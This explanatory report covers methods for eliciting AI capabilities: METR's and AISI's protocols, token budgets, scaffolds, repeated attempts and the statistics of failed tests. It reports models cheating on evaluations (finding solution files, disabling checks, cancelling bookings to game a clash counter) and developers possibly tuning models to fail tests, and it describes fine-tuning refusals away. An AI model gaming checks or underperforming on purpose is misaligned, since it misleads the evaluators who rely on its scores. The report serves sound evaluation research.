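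Evaluators can also let the model try several times and select the best answer. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves the booking problem 30 percent of the time has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of producing at least one correct plan in five independent attempts. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a model that misreads a rule once is likely to misread it again.

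The evaluator also has to recognize which answer is correct. A program can check a booking plan, but no simple program can check whether a summary of a referral letter left out something important. The evaluator can take the most common answer or have another model choose, but both methods sometimes pick a wrong one.

Whether to report a model's best attempt or its average depends on the use. A receptionist who copies the first summary into a patient's file relies on the average. An intruder looking for a weakness in the clinic's booking system can try a hundred times and needs only one success. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically collect five answers per question and average the grades, though they note that the best answer may be more informative for some risks.

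A larger inference budget gives the model room for longer reasoning, more tool calls and recovery from mistakes. Evaluators cap the budget to keep tests affordable, and the cap seldom mattered with older models because they soon got stuck. The AI Security Institute found that recent models can make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger in hacking tests. In its results on hacking and software tasks, those that would take a person longer also tended to need more tokens, so a fixed budget limits models most on long tasks.

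### Changing the model itself

Even extensive tuning reveals little about an ability if the model refuses to use it. Developers therefore sometimes give evaluators a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. If the developer has published the weights, evaluators can fine-tune the refusals away themselves. If the safeguard is a filter outside the model, as with Anthropic's Fable, evaluators instead need access without the filter.

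Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model has but doesn't use. An evaluator might train the clinic's model on several hundred solved scheduling problems and then test it on new ones. This can work quickly when the model already has most of the ability but fails to apply it to this kind of request. With enough examples, however, the training may teach the model something new, so a good result doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. It does show what someone could train the model to do, which matters if that person might have the weights.

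These methods need very different kinds of access. In the table below, "API" means the connection a program uses to send requests to a model.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Clear instructions, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning | A chat window, though the vendor's system prompt and filters may get in the way |
| Reasoning effort, temperature and token budget | An API that exposes these settings |
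| Tools and scaffolds | An API, and software that the evaluator controls |
| Many attempts with selection | Enough money for repeated runs, and a way to check answers |
| Version without refusals | The developer's cooperation, or downloadable weights |
| Fine-tuning | Downloadable weights, or a training service from the developer |

### METR's guidelines of March 2024

An evaluator can always try another method, so they need a rule for which failures to fix and when to stop. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published what appears to be the first full written procedure. METR was mainly concerned with dangerous abilities, such as carrying out long computer tasks without human help, but designed the procedure to suit other abilities too.

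METR wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, because someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and users of a popular product will try many approaches. METR was also concerned that a developer could adjust a model to fail a particular test while leaving the ability intact. Active elicitation makes this harder to hide.

The evaluator starts with a practice set of tasks (METR calls it a dev set) and a separate test set. The evaluator uses the practice set to experiment with prompts, tools and training. METR suggested using its published tasks for practice and its unpublished ones for the test.

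The next step is basic elicitation. The evaluator fine-tunes the model at least enough to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The scaffold must let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its input. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

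The evaluator then reads the failed attempts and sorts the failures into three classes.

| Class | Two of METR's examples | What the evaluator does on the practice set | What the evaluator does on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it | Fixes it and reruns the task, patches it and continues, or counts the attempt as a success |
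| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Makes an honest effort to improve it | Leaves it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens; its browsing tool can't read certain websites | Looks for a reasonable fix, or decides to treat it as spurious | Leaves it as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |

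A model working on a receptionist's referral letter could show all of these failures. If it replies that it can't read medical documents even though the letter is in its input, the failure is spurious. If it confuses two similar medicines however the evaluator words the request, the failure is probably real. If its summary is too short and leaves out the dosage, there may be a trade-off, because telling the model to write longer summaries would fix this one but could make it run out of space on a long task.

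For doubtful cases, METR suggests that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behavior, and that the failure should recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates a task's difficulty has a bad habit that some training or a reminder could correct, but a model that underestimates some tasks and overestimates others may have a real problem judging difficulty.

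Practice continues until the evaluator has dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator may instead stop after dealing with the five most important causes.

The classification can change the result a great deal. In METR's accompanying example of a full evaluation, level 0 contains tasks that take a person 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on, with each level four times as long as the one before. The evaluator adds up the success rates on all levels to get *L*, then converts the sum into a task length in hours:

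*H* = 4^*L* / 60

One of METR's sample models has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4, and zero above that. Its *L* is 3.34 and its *H* is about 1.7 hours. Suppose a broken tool caused all its failures on level 3, which covers tasks of one to four hours. Once the evaluator repairs the tool, the success rate on that level rises from 0.5 to 1, which raises *L* by 0.5 and doubles *H* to about 3.4 hours.

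METR also lists warning signs of a flawed test. If a model often fails easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. If it sometimes succeeds at very hard ones, a lucky guess may be enough to pass them. Scores that vary widely on repeated runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes. A much higher score on the practice set than on the test set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the methods too closely to the practice tasks. If the total score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence that they are gaming the test.

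Finally, the evaluators write a report that explains each failure on the test set. They state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough. METR does not expect them to prove that no such improvement exists, because a team that tried a hundred ideas might find one that works within a week. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the result.

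This is demanding work. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, and it designed the full evaluation for a budget of a few million dollars. The result still depends on the judgment of evaluators, who can make the model look more capable by wrongly labeling a real failure as spurious, or less capable by missing an easy fix. METR addresses this by letting a third party read the records of the test runs and check the labels.

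METR released the whole collection as a beta, version 0.1, and called its elicitation advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these classes. The guidelines are therefore mainly useful for organizing the work, and a team that follows them carefully can still miss an ability.

METR has since moved to measurement on a larger scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest evaluations of public models, including their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a note on measuring time horizons with Claude Code and Codex. This matters for elicitation because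 a developer's own scaffold might get more out of its model than an outsider's.

METR's latest tests also include work that no program can grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Elicitation is harder on such tasks because an evaluator can't easily select the best of a hundred attempts if an expert has to read every one.

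METR also now sometimes gets much deeper access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Readers get a better-informed conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

The 2024 work is still in use. The International Network refers people who test agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to METR's example protocol.

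### The UK AI Security Institute's protocol

Teams at the AI Security Institute (AISI) used to run elicitation experiments in different ways, which made it hard to compare results or learn from one another's work. Its science of evaluations team therefore spent two months standardizing the experiments and wrote a checklist. AISI concentrates on how to run the experiment, while METR's guidelines concentrate on what to do about a model's failures.

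The experiment needs a baseline, a result from before the evaluator tries to improve the model's performance. Suppose the clinic's model solves 12 of 30 scheduling problems with a plain prompt and 21 with worked examples. Without the first result, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the examples helped. The evaluator should also decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study, a small trial that can reveal a broken tool or an ambiguous question before the expensive runs begin.

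The checklist also covers data. An evaluator must avoid leakage, in which information from the test gets into the preparation, for example when a worked example in the prompt is also a test question. The test questions may also differ in kind from the practice ones, so a prompt that works well on short booking requests may do little for referral letters.

To prevent leakage, the International Network recommends three separate sets of tasks and points to AISI's protocol for details. Evaluators use two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. With 40 scheduling problems, the split could be 3, 28 and 9. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and small sets give imprecise results. If the model solves 6 of the final 9 problems, a standard 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from about 35 to 88 percent.

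The network also warns evaluators not to look at the final set during tuning, which seems to conflict with METR's practice of repairing failures on the test set. METR would argue that a spurious failure has a general fix, such as restoring instructions that a bug had cut off, so the repair doesn't teach the model anything about the particular task. That is reasonable for bugs but less convincing for a reminder that an evaluator wrote after seeing the model fail. A careful team would try such a reminder on fresh tasks before counting the gain.

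AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, so their colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The negative results also help readers judge how credible a winning prompt is. A prompt that beat two others is more credible than one that beat two hundred, because with that many candidates one may well come out ahead by luck.

The checklist also covers what the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls craftsmanship. Evaluators fix the worst failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats much of this advice as provisional and has a working group to develop it. Reading the records of test runs is a large part of the job. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 of these records in a case study and describes refusals and faulty tool use that lowered the quality of the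 tests.

How much effort an evaluator needs to make depends on whom they are worried about. AISI distinguishes between people by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A patient with a chat window can ask the clinic's assistant a few clever questions, but a criminal who has stolen the vendor's access key could connect the same model to a scaffold and run it for days. An evaluator who imitates only the patient will therefore learn little about what the criminal could do.

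Tailoring elicitation to each group of users takes a lot of work. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen would ideally have repeated it for each group, using only the tools that group could get. Instead, they did it once with as many promising techniques as they could, to estimate what a highly skilled person could achieve, and acknowledged that this was a compromise.

Some developers make a similar commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to use fine-tuning, groups of cooperating agents and whatever tools work best, with resources similar to those of the people it is worried about. The paper gives the company 75 percent on this point and calls for more detail on what resources the company assumes such people have and how much computing it would spend on fine-tuning. A buyer who reads "we tested the model thoroughly" could ask for the same details.

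### When a test overstates what a model can do

Evaluators who try to avoid underestimating a model can end up overestimating it. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can get a model to score 100 percent by putting the correct answers in the prompt, but that score would not measure how the model handles new questions. Most causes of overestimation are harder to see than this.

A model may have memorized the answers to an exam. If the exam and its solutions were on the web when the developer collected the training data, the model can reproduce them without being able to solve a similar problem. Evaluators can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them private. METR asks evaluators who suspect memorization for specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution, or a high score from a model whose reasoning shows that it didn't understand the task. A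 surprisingly high score is not enough, because the model may be good at the task.

Lucky guesses are common in multiple-choice tests, where a program that picks at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and gives credit when any of them is right, the program's score rises to 1 − 0.75^5, or about 76 percent. Guessing helps less on open questions, but evaluators usually have another model grade the answers. If they then keep only the highest-graded of many answers, they may select ones that the grading model scores too highly instead of better ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically have experts grade 50 of a new model's answers to each set of questions and compare those grades with the automatic ones.

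Tuning prompts on the test questions can produce a high score even when the model has no ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts on the same 20 yes-or-no questions, and the model is only guessing. Each prompt has about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more right. If the results are independent, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of the 50 prompts will score that high. On 20 new questions, the best-scoring prompt would get about 10 right, so evaluators need a final set of questions that they haven't used for tuning.

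A model can also exploit a flaw in the test. It may look up the answers online, find a solution file left on the test computer, or switch off a check it is failing. Suppose the clinic's evaluator asks the model to clear up double bookings and scores it with a program that only counts the remaining clashes. The model could get full marks by canceling every appointment involved. This is a current problem with strong models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and search the records of both successful and failed runs for cheating.

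METR makes it harder to dismiss a success than a failure. When a model passes a task, an evaluator may change and rerun it only if the software contains a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it significantly easier than the first human testers did. Without this rule, a developer who wanted a low score could call every success a fluke.

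## How far do weak prompts and small budgets understate what a model can do?

Evaluators who push a model hard can overestimate its abilities, but a buyer who asks the clinic's assistant a few questions is much more likely to underestimate the model. Experiments now give some idea of how large that underestimate is.

### An ability that works one time in fifty

Suppose the clinic's model can find a way around a booking website's login page in 2 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, with a success rate *p* of 0.02, gives these chances:

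| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

A tester who makes five attempts will probably fail every time and may conclude that the model can't break in, even though an intruder whose program makes 150 attempts will probably succeed.

The formula can mislead when *p* is an average over many tasks. A model with an average success rate of 2 percent on 50 websites might get into each one 1 time in 50, or it might get into one website every time and never into the others. With 50 attempts per website, it would get into about 32 websites in the first case and one in the second.

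Most sets of tasks fall between these extremes. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, the share of unsolved tasks falls as a power law, so each doubling of attempts removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. That is slower than the formula predicts for a single task, where each doubling squares the failure rate (from 36 percent at 50 attempts to 13 percent at 100 and 2 percent at 200). The power law also assumes that the tester can always tell which answers are correct. If the tester has to pick the most common answer or rely on another model's ratings, the gains level off.

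### Larger budgets

A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens. In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and two universities published a broad test of this, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. The models were Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

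The main experiment used five benchmarks. TerminalBench 2.0 tests command-line work, SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair, and FrontierMath tests expert-level mathematics. The models could run commands and Python programs for these three. They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields, or for the hard part of HealthBench, which scores replies to medical conversations against checklists written by doctors.

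All the models used the same simple scaffold. When a run's context grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older material with a summary so that the model could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

Each model did ten runs of each task. In five runs, the only feedback was that the software had saved the answer. In the other five, the feedback was whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

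The table shows how much scores rose on average between the usual budget and the researchers' limit. The last column, calculated from these figures, puts the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
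| TerminalBench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. The test had 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The newer models may also have seen some of the problems in training. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

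TerminalBench's small gain came from a budget only about a third larger, so scores were still rising quite fast. SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing, but its usual limit of 250 steps already allows about 16 million tokens. A tester who stops much earlier will miss a lot. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on these two software benchmarks rose by about 25 percent between one million and ten million tokens. A small budget seemed to be enough only for HealthBench, where all six models leveled off within 16,000 tokens.

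The researchers also included earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. One test consists of 71 exercises in which a model has to break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In the exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the two that leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed most of the steps.

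Other results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) also show that small budgets understate what a model can do. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's comparison of seven models released up to February 2026, reports gains of up to 59 percent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The Decoder reports that about 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens.

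Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models solving tasks that older ones couldn't, and solving them more reliably. They were less consistent in using fewer tokens. So if the clinic's vendor switches to a newer model, a quick retest may show little change even if the new model can do much more with a large budget.

Published scores often come without the information needed to judge this. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not say how many answers a model could submit. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test setup if it omits how the testers elicited those abilities. It describes such claims as typical of the literature.

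### More than one answer

Most tests and nearly all buyers judge a model by its first answer. McFadyen and colleagues compared the first submission with the best result after further submissions in the same run.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
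| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench (hard) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

Performance on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench barely improved with extra tokens but improved a good deal with a second and third answer. Part of the difference on HealthBench comes from the scoring. This comparison counted any answer above the median score of 0.38 as a success, so a modest improvement could turn a failure into a success.

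The figures without feedback overstate the models' performance, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A receptionist who asks the clinic's assistant for three summaries of a letter may therefore get one better than the first, but someone has to recognize which one it is.

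Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Feedback is realistic for programming, where users can run tests to check whether the code works. But someone asking an expert question in a chat window usually can't tell the model that its answer is wrong, so the 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence of what feedback would add in ordinary use.

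The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. With ten runs, the chance of at least one success rose from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench and from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by less than 3 points, and only near the largest budgets. At smaller budgets, the ten short runs did worse than the long run because none of them had enough budget to finish. Repeating short runs is therefore a poor way to test for an ability that needs a long run.

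### How to read a success curve

A single score can't show whether a model had enough tokens to finish. McFadyen and colleagues therefore plot a cumulative success curve, which gives the share of runs that succeed within a given number of tokens.

Suppose the clinic's model makes five runs at a hard scheduling problem. It solves the problem after 400,000 tokens in one run, 2 million in another and 6 million in a third, and fails in the other two. The curve then shows a success rate of 20 percent for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40 percent for 5 million and 60 percent for 10 million. All three are correct scores for the same model on the same problem. The curve can't fall as the budget grows, because any run that succeeds within a smaller budget also counts as a success within a larger one.

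To decide whether a curve is still rising at the limit, the researchers look at the last doubling of the budget:

rate = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Growth is called weak if the rate is below 1. If a score rises from 60 to 60.2 percent over the last doubling of tokens, the rate is about 0.7, which counts as weak. A rise from 60 to 61 percent gives a rate of about 3.3, which counts as still rising.

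If the curve is still rising, the final score is a lower limit on what the model can do with that scaffold. A flat curve shows that more tokens, spent the same way, would add little. The model may still be capable of more, because a missing tool or a poor way of summarizing earlier work can flatten a curve. It may also still be making progress on a few tasks even when the average is flat.

Why runs end helps explain a flat curve. Without feedback, 92 to 100 percent of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. It still had tokens left, and a different prompt or tool might have led it to a new approach. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used up the whole budget, so the limit was part of the problem there.

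### Better prompts and scaffolds on the same model

Two studies from 2026 report very large gains from changing only the setup around a model. Both gains are real, but neither is a good measure of how much a plain prompt understates a model's ability.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues had strong models write scaffolds, also called harnesses, for a weak one, GPT-5.4-mini. The weak model had to answer 3,900 questions, taken from four tests, about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each strong model saw 195 sample questions with answers, could build any software around the weak model, and revised its scaffold several times. The researchers then ran the weak model with the finished scaffold on the full set.

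With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8 percent and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9 percent. With scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3 percent over 57 runs, and the best run reached 91.2 percent. Even with a scaffold it wrote itself, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1 percent.

Some of this was ability that the model already had but didn't show with the plain prompt. On one test with two-option questions, it had scored 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. Every scaffold enforced a clear answer format, and those that checked whether a question asked for the most or the least likely option tended to do better.

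But much of the gain came from the scaffold answering questions in place of the model. In the best run, ordinary code or fixed rules answered 86 percent of the questions. In another run, which scored 87.9 percent, they answered practically all of them, so GPT-5.4-mini contributed almost nothing. Scores tended to be higher when code answered more of the questions. In one run, code answered only 10 percent of them and the score was 66.4 percent, about 18 points above the plain prompt. That is a single run, but its gain is probably closer to what better instructions can get from this model than the best run's 42-point gain.

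A stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less. Its average score rose from 76.1 to 87.1 percent, and nearly all the improvement came from BigToM, the test easiest to answer with code. The scaffold lowered its score in 9 of 20 comparisons on individual tests.

The other study changed only the instructions. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 problems from five older benchmarks to 31 models. On 115 of the problems, the small models did better than the large ones. Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models and asked for brief answers, for example a solution in under 50 words.

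The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, while the small models' fell by 3.1 points from 84.4 percent. The small models stayed ahead overall, but the ranking reversed on two of the five benchmarks. The small models went from leading by 13 points to trailing by 8 on grade-school math, and from leading by 27 points to trailing by 16 on science and technology questions. Brevity did not narrow the gap on a reading test, where a good answer may need several sentences of the passage.

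Hakim concludes that long-winded answers were hiding the large models' abilities. That may be partly right, but the design exaggerates the effect. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them under one wording. Some of those failures were probably accidents of that wording, and almost any new wording would remove a few. Asking for only the answer, without reasoning, also raised the large models to 61.7 percent. On multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter and the original did not, so clearer instructions may explain part of the gain.

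The reversals also rest on only 13 math and 11 science problems, and the models are mostly open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. Even if the 26-point gain is real, it applies to only 7.7 percent of the problems, so it adds only about 2 points to the score on the whole set, provided brevity doesn't lower scores on the rest. These results are a reason to reword the prompt after a surprising failure, but they don't show that large models are generally 26 points better than they look.

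For today's agents, the effect of switching scaffolds varies a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-Bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9 percent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models on office work, each in five scaffolds, and a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 points.

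Changing the scaffold makes less difference on other tests. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, the choice of scaffold moved the average score by less than a point, about as much as repeating the same run, while the models' averages spanned 27 points. Across the benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds and by 16.8 points across twelve models.

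*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold. For most models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another. Spending more did not reliably raise the score.

These comparisons are between finished scaffolds, which already give the model tools and let it react to errors. They show how much of a model's ability a tester misses by picking the second-best scaffold. A buyer with only a chat window may miss much more.

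### "Five to twenty times more training"

The AI Security Institute writes in its protocol that elicitation can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) "between five and twenty times". This often-cited figure for the elicitation gap comes, slightly changed, from a December 2023 paper.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called the compute-equivalent gain to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score using a technique, and a model without the technique would need training compute *C′* to match it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

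The researchers used only results from other papers, looking for cases where a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and math. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

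| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | Many benchmarks |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 | One set of language tasks, less on others |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 | A math benchmark |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 | Following instructions; no gain on many other language tasks |

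Most of these figures are lower limits. According to the paper's summary, most techniques gave a gain of more than 5, and some gave more than 20. Epoch AI's web summary of the paper, under the same title, changed this to "5 to 20x", and AISI also describes it as a range. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a set. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training, because more training tends to help with everything.

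The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes single techniques applied to models from the time of GPT-3, and developers have since built several of those techniques into the models they sell. The clinic's model almost certainly follows instructions already and may reason step by step without being asked, so a tester can't expect those improvements again.

Epoch AI's later estimate, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, was written almost a year after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1. It fits a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. The central estimate is about 10 times as much, with a range of 1 to 100 times.

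For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch attributes roughly half of the gain to the extra training and half to longer reasoning at the time of use. A tester can turn only the longer reasoning on or off. If the total gain is tenfold, longer reasoning accounts for a little over threefold, because the two halves multiply. Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. There seems to be no comparable estimate for the models of late 2026. A buyer will learn more from scores at two or three token budgets than from converting the gain into training compute.

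### What a few questions in a chat window miss

Quick tests understate a model's ability most on long tasks that require tools and have checkable answers, such as writing a working program or finding a weakness in a website. A small budget ends such a task before the model can finish. A chat window may not let the model run a command and see the error. And if a program can check the result, someone can let the model try a hundred times and keep the one that worked.

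Quick tests are more accurate for short answers that depend mainly on knowledge. The medical conversations in HealthBench are the clearest example, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that the flat curve may also reflect their scaffold or the grading model. Writing may be similar, as Epoch notes that OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and text editing from an early version of o1. Reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined.

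Suppose the clinic's manager types three requests into the assistant, and the system prompt doesn't block them. The manager first asks whether two medicines interact. The reply is a fair guide to what the model knows, though a second or third reply might be better. Next, the manager asks for a schedule of 40 appointments that follows many rules. If the schedule breaks a rule, the manager has learned little, because a model that can run a short program might get it right. Finally, the manager asks for a way into the clinic's own booking website, and the assistant offers some general remarks about passwords.

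That last reply is almost no evidence of what the model can do. A question and answer in a chat window take a few hundred tokens, while the attack in The Last Ones took at least 30 million, or about a hundred thousand times as many. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 for AISI's earlier runs at that attack. A patient using the clinic's website probably couldn't use that many tokens, because the vendor's scaffold controls how long the model works, but someone who stole the vendor's access key could.

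## Can testing show that a model lacks an ability?

The assistant's vague remarks about passwords didn't show whether the model can break into the booking website. If it had produced a working way in, the manager would only have needed to rule out luck and a copied answer. A success is therefore close to proof that a model has an ability, but a failure is weak evidence that it lacks one, because a failure can have many other causes.

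Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, quantifies this difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur treats a model as having an ability if some way of asking gets it to do the task. If a test reports a false success 1 percent of the time, one reproduced success multiplies by 100 the odds that the model has the ability. A failure barely changes the odds when the ability is hard to bring out, because a model that has it would fail almost as often as one that doesn't.

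*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry from the assumption that an agent's output can depend only on what it perceives. A doctor who sees the difference between two X-rays can still give the same answer for both, but a person who sees no difference must give the same answer. Similarly, a more capable model can imitate a less capable one, but not vice versa.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has obtained the model's best performance. This is a good reason to distrust a flat statement that a model "cannot" do something. But tests can support narrower negative statements, some of them strong enough to act on.

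### How many failures are enough?

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failures to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a success rate of 1 percent, this gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 failures and no successes.

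The 95 percent figure means that if the model really succeeded 1 percent of the time or more, 299 failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 percent is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
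| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

For more than about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer. Five failures in five questions are consistent with a model that succeeds almost half the time, and many buyers would ask fewer than five.

The table includes 520 because that is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of such requests has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting through all 520 without one, but the chance is 95 percent if it does so once in 10,000 requests. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate and almost no evidence against the lower one. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, too few to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent.

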